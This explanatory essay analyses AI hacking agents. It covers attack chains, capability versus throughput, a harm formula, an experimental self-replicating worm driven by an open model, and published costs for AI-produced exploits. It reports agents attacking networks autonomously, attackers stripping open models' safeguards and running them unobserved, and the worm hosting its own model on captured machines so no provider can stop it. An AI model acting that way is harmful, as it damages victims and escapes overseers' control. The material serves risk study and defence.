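# Automation, cost and scale in AI cyber risk

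## How cyberattacks and AI hacking agents work

AI hacking agents are programs that use a language model to break into computer systems, choosing and carrying out the steps themselves. Security specialists built many of them to test defences, and criminals and state-sponsored groups have since started using them. Much of the worry about these agents is that they may become able to carry out attacks no human could. A question that arises well before then is whether an agent adds any risk if it can do only what a skilled human hacker can already do.

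AI agents may add to cyber risk by increasing the number of attacks, even though a network that keeps out skilled hackers should arguably also keep out a program of equal skill. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that agents do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, but let them attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA cited "numerous incidents" but gave no count, so the size of the effect is unclear from the warning. A year earlier, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, explained that an agent can be useful to an attacker without beating people at a task, because an advantage in speed, scale or scope is enough.

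### From a published flaw to stolen data

A hypothetical dental supply wholesaler has forty employees and an IT contractor who comes in once a month. Its customers order through a web portal that runs on a large vendor's software, which thousands of other firms also use.

In March a security researcher finds a vulnerability in the portal's software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. This one lets a stranger run commands on the portal's server without logging in. The researcher tells the maker privately. If a criminal had found the flaw first and attacked with it before the maker released a fix, it would have been a zero-day, named for the zero days the maker has had to repair it. Zero-days are expensive. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of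 AI* that finding one can take an expert months.

In May the maker releases a patch, an update that replaces the faulty code, and publishes a notice urging customers to install it. The notice includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. For example, CVE-2025-37899 is a real flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. The researcher Sean Heelan found it with the help of an OpenAI model. Once the notice is published, the wholesaler's software contains an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on any system without the patch. Some papers, including Happe and Cito's *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), call this a "one-day".

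Attackers read the notice too. Within a week somebody posts a proof of concept, a demonstration that the vulnerability can do harm. It only makes a test copy of the portal display a harmless message. An attacker needs an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability, and it has to work on real servers with their various versions and settings. Turning a proof of concept into a working exploit takes skilled labour, and defenders have long counted on the delay to give them time to patch.

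The wholesaler's contractor is due on the 28th. On the 19th, an attacker searches the internet for servers that run the portal software and finds the wholesaler's among several thousand. The attacker adapts the exploit to the wholesaler's version and sends it, and the server runs the attacker's commands. One command installs a small program that survives a restart and fetches further commands from a machine the attacker controls. The attacker uses a password found on the server to open the office file store, copies the customer records and, two days later, emails the owner a demand for money.

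Security professionals call such a sequence, from finding a target to stealing money or data or causing damage, an attack chain. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker searches for servers (reconnaissance), adapts the exploit (weaponization) and sends it (delivery), and the server runs it (exploitation). The attacker then installs the small program (installation), which connects back to the attacker (command and control). The theft and the ransom note belong to the last stage (actions on objectives). The attack fails if any stage fails. A patch on the 18th would have stopped this one, and an alarm about unusual outgoing traffic on the 20th might have.

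ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes. These are attacks on public-facing applications, like the wholesaler's portal; phishing (messages that trick staff); the misuse of valid accounts; and attacks on the services that let employees log in remotely.

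### What a hacking agent is

A language model on its own only takes in text and generates more text, so it cannot act on another computer. In 2023, PentestGPT, an early assistant for penetration testers (professionals whom companies hire to attack their own networks), relied on a person to type the commands the model proposed and paste the results back. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three additions have since removed the need for that person: tools, feedback from the system under attack, and a memory that lasts through the job.

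An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line and a web browser, and responds with a request, in a fixed format, to use one of them. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the output to the model's text. The model then reads the longer text and makes its next request. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the budget runs out. At the wholesaler's portal, an agent might open the login page, find a version number, try a public exploit for that version and get an error. If the error showed that the server keeps its files in an unusual place, the agent could adjust its next attempt to match.

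Providers charge for models by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than an English word. The model processes the whole accumulated record again on every turn of the loop, so a long job uses many more tokens than the agent writes. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported the inference cost (the price of running a model) for runs of 100 million tokens in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

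Automated attack tools are much older than language models. A vulnerability scanner sends the same prepared queries to each address on a list and compares the replies with a catalogue of known flaws. An exploit kit bundles finished exploits and tries them in a set order. Both repeat fixed steps and cost almost nothing per target. If a contractor once moved a folder on the target's system, the ready-made exploit fails and the tool goes on to the next address. An agent costs more per address, but it can read the error and try something else. It can also examine things that exist at only one organisation. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems lists custom applications, forgotten subdomains and the edit history of code. In his view, scanning never examined such things closely at most organisations, and there were too few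 skilled people to do it.

Unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, used to depend on ready-made tools, so they could not exploit even a known vulnerability until someone more capable had written the code. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that a commercial coding agent now writes and runs such code on request.

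### How researchers test hacking ability

Most of the evidence on how well agents hack comes from tests of three kinds: competition puzzles, reproductions of real vulnerabilities, and simulated networks.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and whoever submits the string has solved the puzzle. The format is popular largely because a computer can do the scoring. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses four collections totalling 240 puzzles, in categories such as web exploitation, cryptography and forensics, and counts an attempt as failed once it has used $3 worth of model time. Each puzzle has a single undefended target that the solver knows is breakable. Old puzzles also have published solutions. He et al. cite a comparison of the same agents on an old puzzle set and in live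 competitions, which found 71 cases of agents recalling a flag from their training data. Without those cases, the average success rate dropped by 29%.

In the reproduction tests, an agent gets a version of real software that still contains a documented flaw, and must trigger the flaw or write a working exploit. CyberGym has 1,507 such cases from 188 open-source projects. ExploitGym has 898, including flaws in a browser engine and in the core of Linux. Scores depend heavily on what information the testers give the agent. In a 2024 experiment described in the same survey, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had the public CVE description, and 7% when it did not. Those scores don't show what current models can do, but the gap between them suggests how much work a published description can save an attacker. The age of the flaws also matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored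 100% on a set called ExploitBench and 39% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen write-ups of the older ones in training.

Neither format covers a whole attack. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of models, separates single tasks from full operations, which can take an expert weeks or months. Cyber ranges are meant to be closer to full operations. A range is a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities in which the agent must carry out many steps in the right order. AISI's "The Last Ones", for example, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the break-in, and no defenders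 respond to the agent's actions.

A score on any of these tests needs a human baseline, a record or estimate of what people achieve on the same tasks. AISI, for example, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones". It grades its shorter tasks by the experience they require, from that of a technical person with little security background to that of a specialist with more than ten years in the field. It also calculates a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months.

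In an earlier RAND study, novices and technically able users, some with a cybersecurity background, had eight hours and the best chatbots available in August 2025, but almost never solved the harder puzzles. Sperisen's team at RAND then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each in under an hour with plain instructions and a little supervision, and the whole set cost less than $20. The participants were not elite hackers, so the comparison places the agent above capable amateurs but doesn't show how it compares with professionals.

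### The best models and the models attackers use

AI hacking agents are not limited to human levels of skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened AISI cyber range on every completed run. The range had no planted way in, and the models devised new techniques as they went. However, their safeguards were off and there were no human defenders. In Irregular's earlier tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged perfect scores on single tasks in two areas and about half marks for evading detection, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

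These results don't settle the question about human-level agents, because attackers often use cheaper, weaker models. They run agent frameworks at low cost, frequently on open models or through illegal resellers of access to closed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC says these attacks exploit default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar easy openings, for which a top model would be a waste of money. Open models also appeal to attackers because anyone who downloads one can run it unobserved and strip out its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its use and ban accounts.

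The open models that AISI tested in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The strongest of them, GLM-5.2, stalled on average around step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones", well short of what a human expert could do. The NCSC expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

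## Capability and throughput as two separate measures

Capability is the hardest task an attacker or a model can complete, given ample time and money. Throughput is the number of attacks of a given difficulty that an attacker can carry out per unit of time and money. Breaking into the dental wholesaler's portal takes modest capability, because many people could adapt the public proof of concept. The number of such portals one of those people can break into in a week on a $100 budget is a measure of throughput.

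AISI's time horizon expresses capability as a length of time. Throughput is a rate, and an attacker's rate varies with the difficulty of the attack. A criminal group might manage 500 attacks a week on servers with default passwords, two on well-run company networks and none on a large bank.

The slowest step in an attack chain, its bottleneck, sets the throughput of the whole chain. *Constraint Migration* (2026) models attack and defence as series of stages and proves that throughput rises only if every bottleneck improves. Suppose that each week a group can find 1,000 targets, break into 20 and run 50 extortion negotiations. It completes 20 attacks a week. If an agent raises the number of break-ins to 20,000 but people still do the negotiating, the group completes only 50.

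### The four factors of expected harm

A simple formula connects both measures to harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = number of operators × attempts per operator × chance of success × harm per success

An operator here is a person or group that launches attacks. If ten operators each attack 100 firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Doubling any one factor doubles the total.

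An attack must get through every stage to succeed, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of success at each stage, each conditional on the earlier ones having worked. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages completes 33% of attacks. At 90% per stage the figure is 59%, so a small gain in skill at every stage makes the whole attack much more likely to succeed. For the break-in, the attacker needs only one of several routes to work. A 20% chance by phishing and an independent 10% chance through a software flaw give a combined chance of 28%.

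The table shows which factors a rise in each measure moves. It treats help to novices separately, since that changes who can attack.

| | Operators | Attempts per operator | Chance of success | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capability | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Rises, most of all on hard targets | Rises if harder targets have more to lose |
| Higher throughput | May rise, if cheap attacks attract more people | Rises | About the same per attempt, unless speed beats the defenders | Same, or lower if the extra targets are small |
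| Help to novices | Rises | Little direct effect | Rises for novices | About the same |

The entry about speed is the least certain because nobody has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats speed and scale as a "tempo property" of an attack, since many actions in a short time leave people less time to respond. Defenders can also work faster. After an attack in which a swarm of agents took many thousands of actions, the AI company Hugging Face reported that language models had cut the time for one task, reconstructing events, from days to hours.

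Murray and colleagues used their formula to compare nine types of attack with and without AI. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. No factor dominated across the nine, and attempts per operator never contributed the most. I would put little weight on this ranking of the factors, though it seems to count against emphasizing throughput, because most of the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity specialists. Its output included the reasoning that more attempts would bring a greater risk of detection by the police and require more infrastructure. Nine human specialists assessed one of the scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The simulated specialists' estimates were up to 70% lower than theirs for quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

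### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three risks. Capability uplift improves attackers' skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. The third risk, novel risks from autonomous systems, covers automated searches for targets, automated deception of staff, and agents that make attacks more effective and harder to notice.

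The "cost collapse" argument, made in early 2025, held that AI posed a serious cyber risk even though it mainly gave attackers speed and scale, with no breakthrough in what they could do. Some stages of an attack had been so slow and expensive that only well-funded groups attempted them. If AI makes those stages cheap, attacks that were already possible will become common.

The category of novel risks overlaps with the other two. An agent that searches for targets by itself mostly saves labour, which is a gain in throughput. An agent that changes its behaviour to avoid an alarm may get into a network that its owner could not have entered, which is a gain in capability. In both cases, autonomy also removes the need for a person to be present.

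DeepMind's "capability uplift" also combines two effects that the harm formula separates. An expert may use AI to attempt something harder than before, or a novice may use it to do what experts already do. RAND's test of a coding agent on puzzles that novices had failed to solve is evidence about the second effect. A thousand novices who each attack one firm add a thousand operators, while one expert whose agents attack a thousand firms produces the same number of attacks without adding any operators. This matters to the police because arresting the expert would stop all thousand attacks, while arresting one novice would stop only one.

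AI companies use a similar distinction when they decide which models need extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can do something much harder, such as develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model that can handle a reasonably defended target could therefore reach "High" largely because of its throughput.

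### Two thought experiments

If ten expert hackers who together attack 20 targets a week were copied until there were 10,000 of them, all equally skilled and working at the same pace, they would attack 20,000 targets a week. Capability would not change, because no copy could do anything the original ten could not. With the earlier figures of a 5% success rate and $200,000 of harm per success, weekly successes would rise from one to 1,000, and weekly harm from $200,000 to $200 million.

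If a bank could keep out all ten hackers for a lasting reason, such as having no flaw they knew how to find, it can also keep out their copies. The dental wholesaler is worse off because it wasn't worth an expert's time before, but there are now enough experts that some have time to attack it. The calculation assumes that the chance of success and the harm per success stay the same as the number of attacks grows, which they might not if the hackers ran out of good targets.

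A single superhuman hacking program might be able to get into any network on Earth but cost so much to run that its owner uses it only once a year. It would be far more capable than the 10,000 copies, but its throughput would be one attack a year. That attack would have to do about $10.4 billion of harm to match the copies' yearly total.

Damage on that scale has happened before. NotPetya, self-spreading malware, caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. So the superhuman hacker could be just as dangerous as the copies if its owner chose the target well. The owner of the copies needs only a large supply of ordinary targets. A defender might deal with the superhuman hacker by protecting a few critical systems extremely well, but that would do almost nothing against the copies.

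### Old methods, faster and cheaper

In an October 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that agents were automating attacks "at machine speed and global scale". They list four possible advantages for agents, which are speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Sophistication is close to capability, while speed and scale belong to throughput. They thought the most skilled humans would keep an edge for a while, but expected agents to excel in all four eventually. Several of their examples are counts. The company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months, and seven teams in a US government competition found 54 in four hours of computing. Such counts are good evidence of throughput, but they don't show how hard each flaw was to find.

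Jiwon Lim takes a position closer to the cost-collapse argument in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Lim is responding to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system. Lim calls the resulting fears understandable but misplaced, and argues that the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. Lim thinks defenders who fixate on AI-made zero-days are preparing for the wrong threat.

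The security company CrowdStrike, cited by Lim, reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and most of these attacks used familiar techniques. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it starts counting an existing group's attacks once the group adopts AI, so it can rise even if the total number of attacks does not. Lim also cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones, which concerns success more than volume. A tool that writes more and better emails raises two factors of the formula, the number of attempts and their success rate.

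CrowdStrike expects the largest gains to go to moderately resourced groups such as Akira, a ransomware group that has hit more than 250 organisations. According to Lim, such groups can check and use what a model produces but previously lacked the resources to work quickly and at scale. Lim doubts that unskilled attackers gain as much, because they often miss the model's mistakes. RAND's result, in which an agent needed only plain instructions and a little supervision, suggests that this obstacle is shrinking.

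Lim also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and said human operators were still central. That assessment became outdated quickly, given what GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardened range by December. Lim's claim about priorities has held up better. The attacks that Britain's NCSC describes, which use cheap models and default passwords, are the familiar kind that Lim had in mind.

### Worms and the objection from older automation

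If the concern is that old attack methods are becoming cheaper, a sceptic can point out that attackers automated many of them decades ago. The extreme case is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected about 75,000 machines. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of attacking one more target once the attacker has paid for everything reusable, was practically zero.

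Slammer had enormous throughput and no ability to adapt. It could exploit only one flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw six months earlier. A patched machine was safe from Slammer no matter how many copies there were. Other worms have carried several exploits, but always a fixed set that their makers chose in advance.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that has no fixed set of attacks. A language model examines each machine, identifies possible weaknesses and writes an attack for them. If the attack fails, the model tries another approach. The model is an unmodified open model from 2025, small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). When the worm captures a machine with such a processor, it can install a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send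 their queries to that model. Because the model runs on victims' hardware, further infections cost the attacker nothing, and there is no provider that could close the attacker's account.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines included Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices, all with planted weaknesses of types common in real companies. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70%, and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit flaws published after the model's training ended, because it could look up public information about them.

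The network was easy to attack because every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and there was no defensive software. The researchers left out features that would hide the worm. In the main runs the model ran on a shared pool of processors, so those runs did not show that the worm could run on captured hardware alone. In a separate test, the worm set up its model and a new copy of itself on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a small open model can drive an adaptive worm, but it is little evidence of how far one would spread through a defended company.

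A sceptic about AI cyber risk can also cite these results. The AI worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, whereas Slammer reached tens of thousands of machines in minutes. An agent that is slower and costs more per target looks like a poor addition to scanners and exploit kits. The sceptic might add that if cheap, repeated attacks were enough to cause disaster, they would have done so long before language models.

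Older automation made attacks easier to repeat, but adapting one to a particular target still took a skilled person, and skilled people were scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes most of the attack chain, from choosing targets to deceiving staff, as work that used to require skilled operators, and argues that replacing their labour with AI could produce far more attacks. Guan and colleagues describe the old choice as one between tailored attacks, which were too expensive to repeat widely, and worms, which spread widely but only where their fixed exploits worked. Even Metasploit, a popular framework of ready-made exploits, needs a good deal of engineering before it can choose targets and recover from failures on its own.

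Their results partly support the reply. Some of the planted weaknesses were documented software flaws, for which public exploit code often exists. Others were general mistakes, such as bad configurations, for which the worm had to work out its own attack. With each machine weighted equally, the worm succeeded in 52% of attempts on the first group and 55% on the second. A fixed script would probably do much worse on the second group, because it contains nothing written for those particular mistakes.

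I think the reply succeeds for a limited range of targets. The sceptic is right that an agent only adds expense where a reliable exploit works everywhere without changes. An agent also doesn't help against targets where an expert of equal skill would fail. Agents change the number of attacks on the systems in between, which a script can't compromise but a competent person with a free day could. The AI worm experiment can't be used to estimate how many real systems are like that, because the researchers planted a weakness in every machine.

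### Whether money turns one measure into the other

Another objection is that the two measures are not independent, because an attacker can spend money either on more targets or on more tries at a hard one. The AI worm's individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but different copies kept retrying the difficult machines, and the worm eventually took control of most of the network.

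AISI and Irregular found the same effect in their tests of hacking agents. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the testers doubled the token budget. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the larger budget, the average run cost around $10. On longer attacks in simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains.

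Published capability scores depend on how many tokens the testers allowed. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. AISI concludes that a curve showing performance at each token budget describes capability better than a single score.

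The objection is right that the two measures are linked, but the success rate on a target rises more slowly than the number of tokens used. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker who uses all 50 million on one target can expect 0.3 successes. Splitting them across 25 similar targets, at 2 million each, gives an expected 1.25 successes, about four times as many. An attacker who wants money from any victim therefore does better by spreading the budget, while a spy who wants one particular ministry's files has to concentrate it and use far more tokens per success.

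An attacker can spread a budget across too many attempts. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing all spending, including spending on failed attempts, by the number of successes. This cost was high when budgets were very small, because almost nothing worked. It fell as budgets grew, then rose again as agents kept spending after making a fatal mistake. An attacker who cares only about volume would stop each attempt near the budget with the lowest cost per success, well below what the model would need for the hardest tasks it could do.

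Extra money also helps much more on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, rose with the budget, but very unevenly. On a test of defensive investigation, more spending did not meaningfully improve results, often because the agent had already missed the important clue and kept searching in the wrong place. AISI found that additional computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An attacker's agent often can, since an exploit either runs or fails.

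Capability also affects throughput. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Newer models often solve the same task with fewer tokens, so a model that can do harder tasks may also do easy ones more cheaply. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

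Capability and throughput are therefore separate measures. Both depend on the model, but neither can substitute for the other. The difference is clearest at the extremes. More attempts add nothing if a model can't get into a network on any budget. If nearly every attempt on a badly run server already succeeds, a more capable model can improve little except the price. For targets in between, a risk estimate needs to include how many successes a given sum buys at each level of difficulty.

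## What it costs an AI agent to produce an exploit

Published costs for an exploit produced by an AI agent range from less than ten cents to $1,738. The figures come from tests of different models on different software, and some exclude failed attempts. They cover little besides inference, so building the agent and checking its results add to the cost.

### Early estimates and the cost of failure

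*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) provides an early estimate. GPT-4, given public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities and five tries at each, exploited 87% of them. A single try worked 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average. Nearly all of the cost was for text the model read, such as web pages and terminal logs.

If an attacker makes many attempts of similar difficulty, the cost per success is

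cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

which here gives $3.52 ÷ 0.40, or $8.80. For the human comparison, Fang and Bindu's team assumed that an expert would need 30 minutes at $50 an hour, or $25, but they did not time anyone on the 15 flaws. An expert who needed an eight-hour day would have cost $400, and the agent would have been 45 times cheaper instead of about three times. The team presented the numbers only as rough estimates.

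Some of the same researchers then withheld the descriptions, so that the agents had to find the flaws themselves. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a supervising agent sends out other agents, each of which looks for one type of web flaw. With GPT-4, a run cost $4.39 and 18% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $24.40 on average. The assumed cost of using a human instead was $75, for an hour and a half of exploring a website. Two open models cost $0.30 and $1.41 a run but never succeeded.

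The formula gives an average, and luck matters in short campaigns. If attempts cost $3 each and 10% of them work, an exploit costs $30 on average. But an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of producing no exploit, and needs 22 attempts, or $66, for a 90% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working. If an agent cannot understand a particular flaw, more attempts add cost without producing an exploit.

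### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured cost per hour in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several AI agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines for vulnerabilities, and scored them on the difficulty and seriousness of what they found in ten hours. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, divides the work among sub-agents that can run in parallel.

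ARTEMIS ran in two versions. One combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, cost $59 an hour and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other used only GPT-5, cost $18.21 an hour and came seventh, ahead of five professionals. The average US penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

The expensive version submitted 11 findings in the ten hours, nine of them valid, at a cost of roughly $66 per valid finding. The cheap version also submitted 11, six of them valid, at roughly $30 each. The professionals made 69 valid findings, counting duplicates, which would have cost $87 each at $60 an hour. So the expensive version, which could compete with the best professionals, cost about a quarter less per valid finding than they did. This comparison treats all findings as equal, but they weren't. For example, 80% of the professionals found a way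 to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't handle the graphical interface. The agents' hourly prices also leave out the labour of a researcher who watched them at all times.

Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports a much larger gap between human and AI costs, with AI agents spending less than $50 on tasks that would typically cost close to $100,000 if people did them. The original study is *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz. They built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents, hid a flag in each, and tested three leading models of mid-to-late 2025. The models solved nine of the ten challenges. Including failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10.

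Those prices apply when an agent knows which site to attack and can confirm success by finding the flag. When the agents had to search a whole domain for targets, they solved fewer challenges and the cost per success was 2 to 2.5 times as high. Wiz and Irregular also tried an agent on a real security incident. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched it fail started again with a broader search and found the opening in about five minutes, or $5 of a penetration tester's time.

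### Prices for flaws nobody knew about

Finding a new flaw can be cheap in badly written software, though it should cost more than exploiting a published one. In Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, Steven Yu of the security company TrendAI puts the price at about $20 per zero-day. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security spent three days building a system that examines plugins, which are add-on programs for WordPress websites. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical flaws, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Yu warned that the price depends heavily on code quality. Many WordPress plugins are the work of a single volunteer with no security budget.

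WordPress itself is a much harder target. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how a researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026 to find a way for a stranger to take over a standard WordPress site. The work used half of a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, or about $25 by the researcher's estimate. That figure covers one successful, published attempt and excludes the cost of anyone's failed attempts.

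Xiao, Killian and colleagues included failed attempts in their cost estimate. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. None of the contracts had a known flaw, and the attacks took place in a simulation. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract, and produced two working exploits, a success rate of 0.07%. On average, each exploit cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847, a profit of $109. An attacker could lower the cost by filtering out unpromising contracts first.

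Later tests on smart contracts gave very different results. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents attempted 22 real incidents, with up to six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on an existing set of curated tasks. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 a case, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest cost of the three, at $14.92 a case, and the lowest score, at 20.2%. Treating the scores as success rates gives costs of about $1, $11 and $74 per exploit, respectively.

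### Prices for published flaws

Testers working with published flaws know there is something to find. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents a system that rebuilds the vulnerable software and then tries to exploit it. The system reproduced 51% of 841 CVEs at $2.77 per CVE, according to *FORGE* (2026), which describes a similar system. If $2.77 is the average over all 841, each success cost about $5.40. The system failed to set up the software in 110 cases and ran out of time or money in 198.

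*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) covers harder material, known flaws in the Linux kernel. An attempt cost $4.00 or $4.70 on average, depending on the configuration, and took 19 or 34 minutes. Both averages include failed attempts, but the cost of a working exploit is higher. If half the attempts at $4.00 succeeded, for example, each exploit would cost $8.00. In the slower configuration, the most expensive failure cost $31.30, more than twice as much as the most expensive success.

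*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports the lowest price, an average of 8.4 cents over the packages that the agent managed to exploit. Node.js packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into web applications. Such an exploit shows that the package misbehaves when it receives hostile input. To do harm, an attacker still has to find an application that uses the package and passes such input to it.

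In July 2026, Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* reported a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes per verified exploit for disclosed vulnerabilities. Quantro is a security vendor testing its own thesis, and it released tools with the report that let companies see their exposure as an AI attacker would. Because the figure is a median over exploits that worked, it also reflects little of the expensive cases and apparently none of the failures. The news site Forkast notes that the price covers the computing for a proof of concept, not a real attack. The figure is still believable, since it is close to the $2.77 from academic work a year earlier.

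Agents in these tests often start with much of the preparation done. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of how vulnerability-hunting agents use their budget, each agent receives the vulnerable code, the program to attack and the point where it can feed in data. The study does not cover choosing the program or building the test set-up.

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank the prices against each other.

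| Study | What the agent produced | Did the agent know the flaw? | Reported price | Failures counted? | Setup and human checking counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Exploits on test systems | Yes | $8.80 per success | Yes | Neither |
| *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* | Exploits on test systems | No | $24.40 per success | Yes | Neither |
| Lin and colleagues | Reports of flaws in a live network | No | $18.21 or $59 per hour | Yes | Neither |
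| Wiz and Irregular | Flags from purpose-built websites | No, but one was always there | Under $1 to $10 per success | Yes | Neither |
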